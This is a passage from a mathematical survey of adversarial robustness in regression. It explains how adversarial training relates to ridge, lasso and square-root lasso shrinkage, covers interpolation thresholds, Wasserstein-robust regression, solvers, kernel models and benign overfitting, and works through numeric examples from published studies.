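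In the simulations, which use 400 features and 10 or 20 nonzero coefficients, the "optimally robust" model is exactly the zero model. Without label noise, the true coefficients have an adversarial risk of δ²‖β*‖² = 1 for either attack, while the zero model's risk is the variance of the label, m/p. This variance is small in the simulations, only 0.025 or 0.05. By the earlier formula, zero becomes the best prediction against an ℓ2 attack at δ = 1/(c√p). The budget 1/√m is at least this large when m ≤ c²p, or about 0.64p, and the same condition holds for the ℓ∞ attack. Label noise would only lower the budget at which zero becomes best.

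The theorem also allows every coefficient to be nonzero (m = p), but its conclusion fails in that case. The label has variance 1, so both the true coefficients and the zero model have an adversarial risk of 1. The best model halves the coefficients and has a risk of 0.90, however large p is. The proof assumes that m/p tends to zero, which also makes the zero model's risk vanish.

A simple check is to divide the adversarial risk by the risk of always predicting zero. One minus this ratio is the share of the label's variance that the model still explains under attack, much like the usual R². The table gives this share for several examples, using the best coefficients in each.

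| Example | Zero model's risk | True model's adversarial risk | Lowest adversarial risk | Signal given up | Explained under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variances, σ = 1, δ = 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.05 | 1.76 | 23% | 12% |
| Sparse, 20 of 400 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 100% | 0% |
| All 400 nonzero | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 25% | 10% |
| Slow power law, δ = 0.1 | 1.64 | 100 | 0.27 | 5% | 83% |
| Coefficients 1, 1/2, …, 1/400, ℓ∞ attack, δ = 0.17 | 1.64 | 1.25 | 0.51 | 7% | 69% |

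The objection invalidates the sparse example but not the last two rows, where the protected models lose only a small part of the signal and still predict well under attack. In both rows, shrinkage removes many directions or features that help the adversary much more than they improve the predictions.

An analyst can make the same check on real data by centring the label, averaging (|y − xᵀβ| + δ‖β‖)² over held-out examples, and dividing by the average of y². If the ratio is near or above 1, the model is of little use under the assumed attack, even if shrinkage has lowered its adversarial risk considerably.

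### Many features, few underlying causes

In *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021) study data whose structure reduces the conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy. They assume that all p observed features depend on only k hidden variables z. The features are x = Wz, or an increasing function applied to each entry of Wz. They study classifiers and measure fragility by how often an attack can change a correct classification into a wrong one.

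They prove that this rate tends to zero for the classifier with the lowest ordinary error, provided that

δp^(1/2 − 1/q)/σ_min(W) → 0

for an ℓq attack with q ≥ 2. Here σ_min(W) is the smallest nonzero singular value of W, the least amount by which W stretches any direction of the hidden variables. If it is large, every hidden variable leaves a strong trace in the features, and a small change to x can't imitate a real change in z. The classifier that is best on unaltered inputs is then nearly the best under attack as well.

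Suppose each feature is a linear combination of the hidden variables whose weight vector has length one, and W stretches all hidden directions equally. Then σ_min(W) = √(p/k). The condition for an ℓ2 attack is that δ is far below √(p/k), which is easier to meet with more features or fewer hidden variables. For an ℓ∞ attack, the condition becomes δ√k → 0, which doesn't depend on the number of features.

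In simulations with 300 features, Javanmard and Mehrabi found that the fragility of the best classifier fell towards zero as they reduced the number of hidden variables from 300 to 1. This held for ℓ2 attacks of several strengths, with results averaged over 100 random draws. They found the same trend for models fitted to MNIST images, which have 784 pixels but an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 14.

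The structure protects a model only if the model combines many features that reflect the same hidden variables. A classifier that uses only the first feature stays fragile, and Javanmard and Mehrabi prove a lower bound on its fragility that doesn't depend on p or k.

The same mechanism works in linear regression. Suppose y = zᵀθ + noise, x = Wz, and W stretches all directions by √(p/k) as before. The coefficients β = (k/p)Wθ recover zᵀθ exactly and have length √(k/p)‖θ‖₂. With ‖θ‖₂ = σ = 1 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the adversarial risk is 2.05 when p = k but 1.08 when p = 100k. The standard risk is 1 in both cases, so this protection does not reduce ordinary accuracy.

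Some of that gain comes from keeping the budget fixed as features are added. If the budget grew in proportion to √p, as the length of a typical input does, adding features would not help, but having fewer hidden variables still would. The slow power law is the opposite case because its signal extends into thousands of directions in which the features barely vary.

### A bound for any predictor

Linear models are not the only ones that face this conflict. Bahmani (2024), in *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, proves a lower bound for any prediction function f. For squared error,

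R(f) + R_adv(f) ≥ ⅓ max{ E[max over ‖Δx‖ ≤ δ of (f(x + Δx) − f(x))²], 2σ² }.

If a permitted change moves the prediction a long way while the label stays the same, at least one of the predictions before and after the change must be far from the label. So if every accurate predictor is sensitive to small changes in its input, any robust predictor must be less accurate. The second term in the maximum covers noisy labels, which no function of x can predict exactly.

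For a linear model, the first term is δ²‖β‖²/3. By the exact formula, the two risks add up to at least δ²‖β‖², so the general bound is at most a third of the actual sum. In the example with equal variances and δ = 0.5, the bound implies only that the true model's risks add up to at least 0.67, while their actual sum is 3.05. The bound is more informative for the slow power law. The true model has no ordinary error there, so the bound implies that its adversarial risk is at least 33, and the actual value is 100.

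Bahmani also derives a condition under which no linear model can keep both risks close to σ². For ℓ2 attacks, the condition holds when the signal is much stronger than the noise and δ is much larger than σ√(v₁/β*ᵀΣβ*), where v₁ is the highest variance in any direction. This expression equals 0.1 if v₁ = 1 and the signal's variance is 100 times that of the noise.

For other attacks, v₁ becomes the largest possible ratio of βᵀΣβ to the squared dual norm of β. For ℓ∞ attacks on uncorrelated features of variance one, a vector with a single nonzero coefficient has a ratio of 1, so v₁ does not fall as the number of features p grows. Bahmani instead takes the ratio to be 1/p, which would make robustness harder with every added feature.

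Low standard risk doesn't guarantee a smooth predictor, even when a smooth one exists. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* compares methods that fit noisy training data exactly with methods that don't have to. For smooth target functions, the best methods of both kinds converge at the same rate in standard risk. When an adversary alters the inputs, the exact-fitting methods converge more slowly or may not converge at all.

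## Adversarial training as a way of shrinking

The last three sections mostly assumed that the analyst knows β*, Σ and σ². In practice she has n training examples, and the direct way to prepare for an attack is to minimise the worst-case error on them. The worst-case formula for a single input applies to each example, so adversarial training minimises

(1/n) Σ (|yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ| + δ‖β‖)²,

where ‖β‖ is again the dual norm for the attack. She never has to construct an attacked input. The budget δ describes the attack, but it also controls how much the coefficients shrink, as λ does in ridge regression and the lasso.

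### The objective beside ridge and the lasso

Let MSE and MAE be the mean squared error and mean absolute error on the unaltered training data. Expanding the square shows what each method adds to the MSE.

| Method | Added to the MSE |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression | λ‖β‖₂² |
| Lasso | λ‖β‖₁ |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 2δ·MAE·‖β‖₂ + δ²‖β‖₂² |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 2δ·MAE·‖β‖₁ + δ²‖β‖₁² |

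For ℓ∞ attacks, the cross term looks like a lasso penalty, but its weight is 2δ·MAE instead of a fixed λ, so the penalty becomes lighter as the fit improves. Most of the differences between adversarial training and ordinary shrinkage come from this changing weight.

### One training example

Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, work through the smallest possible case: an ℓ2 attack and a single example with y = 1 and ‖x‖₂ = 1. Any part of β perpendicular to x adds to the norm without changing the prediction, so the best coefficients have the form β = ax. The adversarial error is then the square of

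|1 − a| + δ|a|.

Between a = 0 and a = 1 this is a straight line, 1 − (1 − δ)a. If δ is below 1, the line slopes downwards and the minimum is at a = 1, where the model fits the label exactly. If δ is above 1, the line slopes upwards and the minimum is at a = 0. If δ is 1, the line is flat and every a from 0 to 1 is equally good. Raising the budget δ from 0.99 to 1.01 therefore takes the best coefficient from no shrinkage to zero.

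Ridge regression, by contrast, minimises (1 − a)² + λa² on the same example. The solution is a = 1/(1 + λ), which falls gradually as λ grows and stays strictly between 0 and 1 for every positive, finite λ.

### Exact fit below one budget, zero above another

With more examples there are two thresholds instead of one. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, derive both.

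The upper threshold is the budget at which the coefficients become zero. Write X for the matrix whose rows are the training inputs and y for the vector of labels. If β moves a small distance h away from zero in direction b, the MSE falls by about 2h·yᵀXb/n and the cross term rises by 2δh‖b‖·‖y‖₁/n. The largest possible ratio of yᵀXb to ‖b‖ is ‖Xᵀy‖, measured in the attack's norm. Zero is therefore the best solution exactly when

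δ ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁.

This is the training-data version of the earlier threshold for a known distribution. As n grows, the two agree for Gaussian data.

The lower threshold matters when there are at least as many features as examples and the inputs are linearly independent, so that some β fits every label. Start from the minimum-norm interpolator and let the model miss label i by a small amount h. The squared error is then only h²/n, which is negligible, but the cross term rises by 2δ‖β‖h/n. In return the norm can fall, by at most |α̂ᵢ|h, where α̂ᵢ is the rate at which the smallest possible norm changes with label i. The last term of the objective then falls by 2δ²‖β‖·|α̂ᵢ|h. The exchange pays only if δ|α̂ᵢ| exceeds 1/n, so the minimum-norm interpolator is optimal for every budget up to

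δ̄ = 1/(n · largest |α̂ᵢ|).

Standard software can compute the rates α̂ᵢ by maximising αᵀy subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1. Ridge regression and the lasso have no such threshold. In both, missing a data point by a small amount h adds only h²/n to the mean squared error but lowers the penalty term by an amount proportional to h, so any positive penalty stops the model from fitting the data exactly.

Two perpendicular inputs of length 1, with labels 1 and 2, show what happens between the thresholds under an ℓ2 attack. The smallest coefficient norm that fits both labels is √(1² + 2²) = √5. This norm changes fastest with the second label, at a rate of 2/√5 ≈ 0.89, so the lower threshold is δ̄ = 1/(2 × 0.89) ≈ 0.56. The upper threshold is √5/3 ≈ 0.75.

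| δ | Prediction for label 1 | Prediction for label 2 |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.56 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1.85 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| 0.75 and above | 0 | 0 |

The jump has become a steep but continuous slide. Adversarial training gives up the larger label first and keeps fitting the smaller one exactly until δ is about 0.72, whereas ridge regression would shrink both predictions by the same factor. (The 2022 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues gives a simpler sufficient condition for an exact fit, that δ is below the smallest nonzero entry of X. That is wrong when there is more than one example. For inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) it would guarantee an exact fit for any budget below 1, but at δ = 0.75 the exact fit has an adversarial error of 2.81 and the zero model 2.50.)

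For perpendicular inputs of equal length, the upper threshold equals the lower one multiplied by the ratio of the largest absolute label to the average absolute label. If all the labels have the same absolute value, the thresholds coincide and the solution jumps, as it does with one example.

When uncorrelated features far outnumber examples, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other. For standardized features and 60 Gaussian labels, the lower threshold is then about 5% of a typical input's length, and the upper one is about three times as large. Training against any ℓ2 attack weaker than the lower threshold gives the same model, the minimum-norm interpolator, which fits all the noise in the training labels. The next section covers how this model's robustness on new inputs depends on the number of features.

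### Between the thresholds

For stronger attacks, adversarial training can give exactly the same coefficients as ridge regression or the lasso. Ribeiro and colleagues prove this for the case where the features are centred, all labels are positive, and ‖β‖ at the solution is no larger than the smallest value of yᵢ/‖xᵢ‖.

The third condition keeps every prediction at or below its label, so no residual is negative. The MAE is then the average label ȳ minus the average prediction, which is zero because the features are centred. The cross term becomes 2δȳ‖β‖, where 2δȳ doesn't depend on β, so the terms added to the MSE depend on β only through its norm. The solution therefore has the lowest MSE of all coefficient vectors whose norm is no larger than its own, so for some λ it is a lasso solution for ℓ∞ attacks and a ridge solution for ℓ2 attacks.

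These conditions describe an unusual model with no constant term, whose predictions average zero and all lie below the labels. If the analyst centres the labels, as most analysts do, many residuals are negative and the proof no longer applies.

The 2023 paper also argues that the match holds approximately in large samples if the inputs are symmetric around zero. The argument treats the sign of each residual as unrelated to the input. This is nearly true when noise dominates the residuals, but a heavily shrunken model's predictions are too close to zero, so its residuals tend to have the same sign as the signal xᵀβ*. The conclusion still holds for Gaussian data and large samples, because the adversarial risk then depends on β only through R and ‖β‖.

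Ribeiro and colleagues plotted the ten coefficients of models fitted to the diabetes data for a range of penalties and budgets. When they matched the models by ‖β‖₁, the lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training were almost indistinguishable, even where the conditions of the proof failed. Both set some coefficients exactly to zero. Ridge regression and ℓ2 adversarial training also gave similar coefficients, except when the penalty or budget was large. The ridge coefficients shrank gradually as λ grew, whereas the 2022 paper reports that all ten adversarially trained coefficients dropped to zero at a budget of about 0.3.

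### A budget that needs no estimate of the noise

Shrinkage also protects against chance correlations between the noise and the features, and here the moving weight has a practical advantage. Suppose that the labels were pure noise, y = ε. The lasso sets every coefficient to zero only if λ is at least 2‖Xᵀε‖∞/n. If the noise doubles, so does this λ, and the analyst usually doesn't know how noisy the labels are. For ℓ∞ adversarial training, the upper threshold from above gives the corresponding budget as

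‖Xᵀε‖∞/‖ε‖₁.

Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the budget stays the same.

Ribeiro and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. If δ is more than three times this ratio, the fitted coefficients β̂ satisfy

(1/n)‖X(β̂ − β*)‖₂² ≤ 8δ‖β*‖₁(‖ε‖₁/n + 10δ‖β*‖₁).

The left side is the average squared error in recovering the signal at the training inputs, with no attack. For Gaussian noise and features no larger than M, a budget proportional to M√(log p/n) is enough with high probability, and the error then shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The matching lasso penalty is proportional to Mσ√(log p/n), so setting it requires knowing σ.

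One can therefore set δ to a multiple of ‖Xᵀξ‖∞/‖ξ‖₁, where ξ is a vector of random Gaussian numbers, one for each training example. With ten uncorrelated features of variance one, this ratio is typically about 0.11 for 442 examples and 0.011 for 100 times as many.

A budget chosen this way is unrelated to what an attacker can do. It shrinks as the data accumulate, because chance correlations become weaker, but an adversary who can shift a measurement by half a standard deviation can still do so however many examples the analyst collects. The analyst therefore has to choose between a shrinking budget, which suits accurate prediction on unaltered inputs, and a fixed one, which suits protection against an adversary.

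The square-root lasso was already known for not needing the noise level. Squaring its objective, √MSE + λ‖β‖₁, gives

MSE + 2λ·√MSE·‖β‖₁ + λ²‖β‖₁²,

which is the objective of ℓ∞ adversarial training with √MSE in place of the MAE. Both measures of error grow in proportion to the noise, so both methods adjust their penalties automatically. For Gaussian residuals √MSE is about 1.25 times the MAE, so at equal settings the square-root lasso penalises somewhat more heavily.

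### Rows, columns and whole distributions

The two methods also correspond to different adversaries. In robust regression, the adversary adds a matrix Δ to the training inputs X to make the total error ‖y − (X + Δ)β‖₂ as large as possible, and the analyst picks the β that minimizes this worst-case error. The chosen β depends on the limits on Δ.

If the limit applies to each row, every example can change by up to δ. This is adversarial training, since minimising the length of the error vector is the same as minimising the mean of its squared entries.

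If the limit applies to each column, the adversary can change each feature's column j by a vector ζⱼ of ℓ2 length at most δ, spread over all the examples. Let e = y − Xβ be the vector of residuals. The change to column j adds −βⱼζⱼ to e, so the new residual vector has length at most ‖e‖₂ + δ‖β‖₁. The adversary reaches this maximum by making every ζⱼ parallel to e, with the sign that enlarges the errors. Ribeiro and colleagues credit this result, which leads to the square-root lasso, to Xu, Caramanis and Mannor. Because ‖e‖₂ is √n times √MSE, a column limit of δ corresponds to λ = δ/√n. The 2023 paper leaves out the factor √n. The 2022 version doesn't need it because it defines the square-root lasso without averaging over the examples.

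The column adversary changes each example in proportion to its residual, so poorly fitted examples change the most, whereas the row adversary changes every example by the same amount.

The September 2026 paper by Stefansson and colleagues joins the two methods through the Wasserstein distance. This measures how far one has to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into another. The version of order q takes the cheapest way of moving it, averages the q-th power of the distances moved, and takes the q-th root. In distributionally robust regression, the analyst minimises the expected squared error under the worst distribution within distance δ of the training data. Labels may not move. (Stefansson and colleagues write p for the order, which here is the number of features.)

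They prove that this problem is adversarial training with a separate budget tᵢ for each example, where the average of tᵢ^q may not exceed δ^q. As q goes to infinity, the constraint becomes tᵢ ≤ δ for every example, which is ordinary adversarial training. Setting q = 2 gives the root-mean-square limit described earlier, and therefore the square-root lasso when input changes are measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

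Suppose two examples have residuals of 1 and 3, and δ‖β‖ = 1. With equal budgets, the worst-case error is (2² + 4²)/2 = 10. With q = 2, the adversary divides the budget in the ratio 1 to 3, and the error rises to (√5 + 1)² ≈ 10.5. Orders below 2 don't work for squared error because the adversary could make the error arbitrarily large by moving a tiny share of the probability extremely far. The squared error would grow faster than the budget used.

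The properties of the two special cases hold for all orders from 2 upwards. None of these methods requires knowing the noise level, all reach zero coefficients at a finite budget, and all interpolate below a positive budget when there are more features than examples. This interpolation threshold is the same for every order above 2, and for the square-root lasso it is at least as high and usually higher. In the example with two perpendicular inputs, now with q = 2 and an ℓ2 norm, the interpolation threshold and the budget at which the coefficients reach zero both equal 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, so the model jumps from an exact fit to zero coefficients.

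Stefansson and colleagues also ran simulations with orders 2, 3, 6 and infinity. The error in recovering the signal fell in proportion to 1/n with ten independent features, five of them relevant, and in proportion to 1/√n with two correlated features. The order hardly affected the rate in either case, and they leave open whether it matters much in other problems. An analyst who only needs accuracy on unaltered inputs can therefore choose whichever of these methods is most convenient. For protection, the order should match the attacker, which means using ordinary adversarial training if the attacker has the same budget for every input.

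### Tests on patients and wheat

Ribeiro and colleagues tested these results on simulated data and on two real data sets. For prediction tests on the diabetes data, they turned the ten measurements into a larger set of random cosine features, so that there were more features than patients. These tests therefore give little evidence about a model that uses the ten measurements directly. In all the simulated and real examples, the training error dropped to zero at the predicted budget δ̄.

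The other real data set, MAGIC, holds the genomes and measured traits of 504 lines of wheat. Ribeiro and colleagues predicted one trait from genetic variants, using 252 lines for training and 252 for testing. They drew between 1,000 and 16,000 variants at random and repeated the experiment five times. On unaltered test data with 1,000 variants, the lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training, each with its best setting, clearly beat the interpolator with the smallest ℓ1 norm. With more variants, the three methods performed about equally well. Tuning the lasso's penalty or the adversarial budget therefore mattered most when there were only a few times as many features as training examples.

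They also tried the noise-free recipe on the wheat data. With δ set to 0.5 times the random ratio, ℓ∞ adversarial training performed about as well as a lasso with a penalty chosen by five-fold cross-validation. The theoretical factor of 3 proved too conservative, so they chose 0.5 by experiment. The recipe therefore avoids a search over λ but still requires someone to choose a multiplier, and one data set can't show whether 0.5 works elsewhere.

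Ribeiro and colleagues compared training budgets by their error on attacked test data, in both simulated and real examples, and found that the best training budget is not always the budget of the test attack. With unlimited data the two would coincide, because the training objective would equal the adversarial risk. With limited data, the model fits the training labels more closely than new ones, so the cross term is too small during training. For an interpolator it is zero, even though the model makes errors on new inputs that an adversary can enlarge. Training at the test budget can therefore shrink the coefficients too little. An analyst can instead choose the training budget by cross-validation, measuring the worst-case error on the held-out data at the budget she expects from the attacker.

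The wheat experiment is better evidence about shrinkage than about protection against adversarial changes. A variant is present or absent, so a change of 0.01 in every variant doesn't correspond to any possible plant. A laboratory error would flip a few entries, which is closer to an ℓ1 attack.

### Solving the problem with repeated ridge regressions

In their first experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues used general-purpose software for convex problems, which is slow with many features. More recent solvers use the fact that for positive u and v

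(u + v)² = the smallest value of u²/η + v²/(1 − η) for η between 0 and 1,

with the minimum at η = u/(u + v). Take u = |yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ| and v = δ‖β‖₂ for each example. With every η held fixed, the adversarial objective becomes a ridge regression with weighted examples. The solver alternates between fitting this regression and updating the weights wᵢ and the penalty:

wᵢ = 1 + δ‖β‖₂/|yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ| and λ = δ² + δ·MAE/‖β‖₂.

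These formulas show two differences between ℓ2 adversarial training and ordinary ridge regression. In adversarial training, the penalty rises with the training error instead of being chosen in advance, and examples that the model already fits well get extra weight. An example's weight grows without limit as its residual approaches zero, which is why the method fits some labels exactly. In practice, the solver adds a small constant to keep the weights finite.

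Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, report that the procedure usually converges within a few rounds. Stefansson and colleagues extend it to ℓ∞ attacks and to all Wasserstein orders of 2 or higher, and compare it with a second solver that treats the analyst and the adversary as players in a game and solves for both at once. The two solvers gave nearly identical results, and the reweighting method was faster on larger samples.

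People who train neural networks adversarially use stochastic gradient descent, which changes the coefficients slightly after each example. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analyses this method for models with many features, Gaussian inputs and a fresh example at every step. For squared error, the risk changes as it would in least squares with a ridge penalty, up to constant factors, except that the learning rate and the penalty both vary during training. If training converges, it reaches a ridge solution with the final penalty.

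The gradient that determined the best shrinkage for a known distribution shows why. On average, each update is an ordinary least-squares step, with its learning rate multiplied by 1 + cδ/A, plus a pull towards zero like that of a ridge penalty. The penalty λ depends on A = √R/‖β‖₂ as before, but A now changes as the model learns. With uncorrelated features of variance one, ‖β*‖₂ = σ = 1 and δ = 0.5, λ is about 5.5 when the coefficients have reached a tenth of their true size and falls to 0.93 at the optimum.

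Sabelli also proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best coefficients, even without label noise. In ordinary least squares without noise, a small enough constant rate does guarantee it, because every example's gradient is zero at β*. Under attack, each example still has an error at the optimum, so its gradient keeps moving the coefficients. Analysts using this method should therefore reduce the learning rate over time, or use one of the solvers above.

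### Kernel models

The kernel paper by Ribeiro and colleagues extends the approach to kernel regression, where the number of computed features can be infinite. If the adversary can change these features by up to δ, the worst-case squared error is (|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)², where ‖f‖ measures the size of the coefficients on the computed features. The same reweighted ridge procedure finds the best model.

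The formula also gives an upper bound on the damage from any change to the input itself that moves the features by at most δ. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²), the bound covers input changes of length up to √(log(2/(2 − δ²))/γ). The paper prints δ instead of δ² in this expression, which overstates the protection. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the correct limit is 0.07, while the printed version gives 0.23.

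Ribeiro and colleagues attacked several models on Abalone, a standard regression data set. The table shows the share of the label's variance that each model explains. A negative value means the model does worse than always predicting the average label.

| Training method | No attack | ℓ2 attack, 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature attack, δ proportional to 1/√n | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
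| Feature attack, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature attack, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Training on ℓ∞-attacked inputs | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

The ridge penalty selected by cross-validation on unaltered data gave good ordinary accuracy but no protection against the stronger attack. Adversarial training with the default budget matched that accuracy and was much more robust. Training with the largest budget kept the most accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, but reduced the variance explained on unaltered inputs by a third.

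Training directly on attacked inputs hardly helped, which is surprising because the test used the same attack. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the direct problem is harder to optimise. For a nonlinear model, the worst input change has no formula, so the training procedure has to search for it and may find only a weaker one. The last row therefore probably understates what training on inputs could achieve. The comparison with kernel ridge regression doesn't have this weakness, because software can solve both training problems almost exactly.

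## Shrinkage learned from limited data

A model fitted to a small sample usually has coefficients that are too large even for unaltered inputs, because it fits some of the noise in the training labels. Shrinking them reduces the effect of that noise and limits how much an adversary can change the predictions, so at first the error falls on both unaltered and attacked inputs. Beyond some point, more shrinkage still helps against the attack but reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs.

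### Noise lengthens the coefficients

Start with more examples than features (n > p), where the features are uncorrelated Gaussians of variance one. Least squares then gives β̂ = β* + e, where e is the estimation error. With many features, e is nearly perpendicular to β*, so the squared lengths add:

‖β̂‖₂² ≈ ‖β*‖₂² + ‖e‖₂², where ‖e‖₂² ≈ σ²p/(n − p).

Ribeiro and Schön take the second formula from earlier work by Hastie and colleagues. With two examples per feature, ‖e‖₂² is as large as the noise variance σ². The same error also raises the standard risk by ‖e‖₂², so the model is both less accurate and more sensitive to adversarial input changes.

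Multiplying β̂ by a factor s changes the standard risk to σ² + (1 − s)²‖β*‖₂² + s²‖e‖₂² and the length of the coefficients to s‖β̂‖₂. The table uses ‖β*‖₂ = σ = 1 and an ℓ2 attack with δ = 0.5. Its last three columns give the adversarial risk without shrinkage, with the best s for unaltered inputs, and with the best s under attack.

| Examples per feature | Best s, no attack | Best s, attack | Risk, s = 1 | Risk, best s for no attack | Risk, best s for attack |
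|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 4.10 | 2.32 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 2.28 | 2.12 | 1.82 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.52 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 1.76 |

With two examples per feature, reducing s from 1 to 0.5 lowers the standard risk from 2 to 1.5 and the adversarial risk from 4.10 to 2.32. Reducing s further, from 0.5 to 0.11, raises the standard risk but continues to lower the adversarial risk. Below 0.11, both risks rise.

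An analyst who tunes the shrinkage on unaltered data would stop near 0.5. She would still get 84% of the possible reduction in adversarial risk. With ten examples per feature she would get only 34%, and with unlimited data none. More data therefore makes ordinary tuning a worse substitute for planning against an attack. (With two examples per feature there is also little left to protect, since always predicting zero has a risk of 2.00.)

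### Sample size and the two risks

Javanmard and colleagues study adversarial training when n and p grow with n/p fixed, so estimation error never disappears. The features are again uncorrelated Gaussians with variance one, the attacks are bounded in ℓ2 norm, and the signal-to-noise ratio stays constant as p grows.

The training problem depends on a random matrix with n rows and p columns. Javanmard and colleagues rewrite the problem so that this matrix enters linearly, and use a theorem on Gaussian matrices to replace it with two random vectors. This leaves an optimisation over five numbers. The solution gives the length of β̂ and the distance between β̂ and β*, which together determine both risks.

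In their results, a small or moderate training budget lowers the standard risk when n is smaller than p, and the drop is steepest when n/p is close to 1. When n is larger than p, the benefit fades as data accumulate. At ten examples per feature, the standard risk barely changes as the budget first increases from zero, and then it rises. Simulations averaged over 100 random data sets gave the same pattern. The table above suggests why the risk changes so little at first, since with ten examples per feature the best shrinkage for ordinary accuracy lowers it only from 1.11 to 1.10.

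Javanmard and colleagues fixed the test attack at δ = 0.5, varied the training budget, and plotted the resulting pairs of standard and adversarial risk. As the number of examples per feature, n/p, grows, these curves approach the best trade-off curve for a known distribution. Javanmard and colleagues also prove that in the limit, some training budget reaches each point on that best curve. When n/p is small, the whole plotted curve lies above the best one, so no training budget reaches it.

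The standard risk of ordinary least squares rises sharply as the number of features p approaches the number of training samples n, then falls as p grows past n, a pattern called double descent. Adversarial training shows the same pattern, but the peak moves to larger values of p/n as the training budget grows. This is probably because the peak occurs where the model starts to fit the training data exactly, and with a larger budget, an exact fit becomes optimal only with more features.

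### Interpolators with many features

With more features than examples, the minimum-norm interpolator fits every training label, noise included. For uncorrelated features of variance one, its standard risk and squared length are approximately

R = σ² + (1 − n/p)‖β*‖₂² + σ²n/(p − n) and ‖β̂‖₂² = (n/p)‖β*‖₂² + σ²n/(p − n).

Both terms in the length shrink as p grows. Ribeiro and Schön prove that ‖β̂‖₂ falls at least as fast as √(n/p) with high probability, provided that the distribution of the inputs looks the same in every direction. They conclude that adding features makes the interpolator more robust to ℓ2 attacks. One of their examples has ‖β*‖₂² = 2, σ² = 1 and a budget of δ = 2, for which the formulas give:

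| p/n | Standard risk | ‖β̂‖₂² | ℓ2 adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (least squares) | 1.11 | 2.11 | 14.4 |
| 1.5 | 3.67 | 3.33 | 28.2 |
| 3.4 | 2.83 | 1.00 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 2.91 | 0.31 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 2.99 | 0.03 | 4.1 |
| All coefficients zero | 3.00 | 0 | 3.0 |

The adversarial risk falls as features are added, and ends up well below that of least squares with plenty of data, because the model's coefficients shrink towards zero. The model keeps only a fraction n/p of the true signal, and always predicting zero would have lower adversarial risk than any of the fitted models in the table.

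The second model, which has 20 hidden factors, gives better evidence that extra features can help. With 200 training examples, the interpolator's ℓ2 adversarial risk kept falling as features were added, and ended lower than it ever was with fewer features than examples. The standard risk also falls, because each new feature is another noisy measurement of the same factors.

The ℓ1 norm, which matters for ℓ∞ attacks, behaves differently. Without noise, the interpolator is the projection of β* onto the n-dimensional space spanned by the training inputs. In simulations, Ribeiro and Schön found that the ℓ1 norm of such a projection is about 0.8√n‖β*‖₂ regardless of the number of features, and they state this as a conjecture.

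A short argument supports the formula when p is much larger than n. Most of the projection then points in a random direction, so its entries are nearly Gaussian, and their average absolute value is c ≈ 0.80 times their root-mean-square value. Multiplying that average by the number of entries, p, gives an ℓ1 norm of about c√n‖β*‖₂. The formula can't be exact when n is close to p, because at n = p the projection is β* itself, whose ℓ1 norm can be anywhere from ‖β*‖₂ to √p‖β*‖₂.

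The noise part behaves in the same way. With 100 examples and ‖β*‖₂ = σ = 1, going from 1,000 to 100,000 features reduces the interpolator's ℓ2 norm from 0.46 to 0.045, but its ℓ1 norm only from 11.6 to 11.3. An ℓ∞ adversary with a fixed budget loses almost nothing. (If the features shrink as their number grows, the ℓ1 norm can even increase, as described earlier.)

More data can also make an interpolator worse. With 1,000 features and ‖β*‖₂ = σ = 1, going from 100 to 900 examples raises ‖β̂‖₂² from 0.21 to 9.9 and the standard risk from 2.0 to 10.1. Both increase because the interpolator fits noise in directions where the training inputs barely vary. A modest ridge penalty prevents most of the increase.

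### Benign overfitting

A model can sometimes fit noisy training labels exactly and still predict new labels almost as well as possible. Bartlett and colleagues called this benign overfitting and worked out when it happens in linear regression. The signal must lie mostly in far fewer than n high-variance directions, and there must be a "tail" of far more than n low-variance directions to absorb the noise.

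Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, study the minimum-norm interpolator in this setting, measuring error against the noise-free signal. They prove that as n grows, its excess standard risk, R − σ², tends to zero, but its adversarial risk under any fixed ℓ2 attack budget grows without limit. The true coefficients have a fixed length, so their adversarial risk stays bounded.

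To see how this happens, let T be the total variance of the tail directions. The tail part of each training input has squared length of about T and is nearly perpendicular to the tail parts of the other inputs. The interpolator can therefore fit the noise εᵢ in one label by adding εᵢ/T times the tail part of that input to its coefficients. This corrects the prediction for example i and hardly affects the others. The tail of a new input is nearly perpendicular to all these additions, so they also do little harm on unaltered data. But their combined squared length is about

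nσ²/T,

and an adversary can move the input straight along them. Hao and Zhang's theorem requires σ² to be much larger than T/n, which is exactly the condition for this length to grow without limit.

Suppose one feature has variance 1 and a true coefficient of 1, and many weak features with a total variance of 1 have true coefficients of zero. Let σ = 1 and δ = 0.1. The table compares the interpolator to ridge regression with penalty λ = 1/√n. All risks are measured against the noise-free signal.

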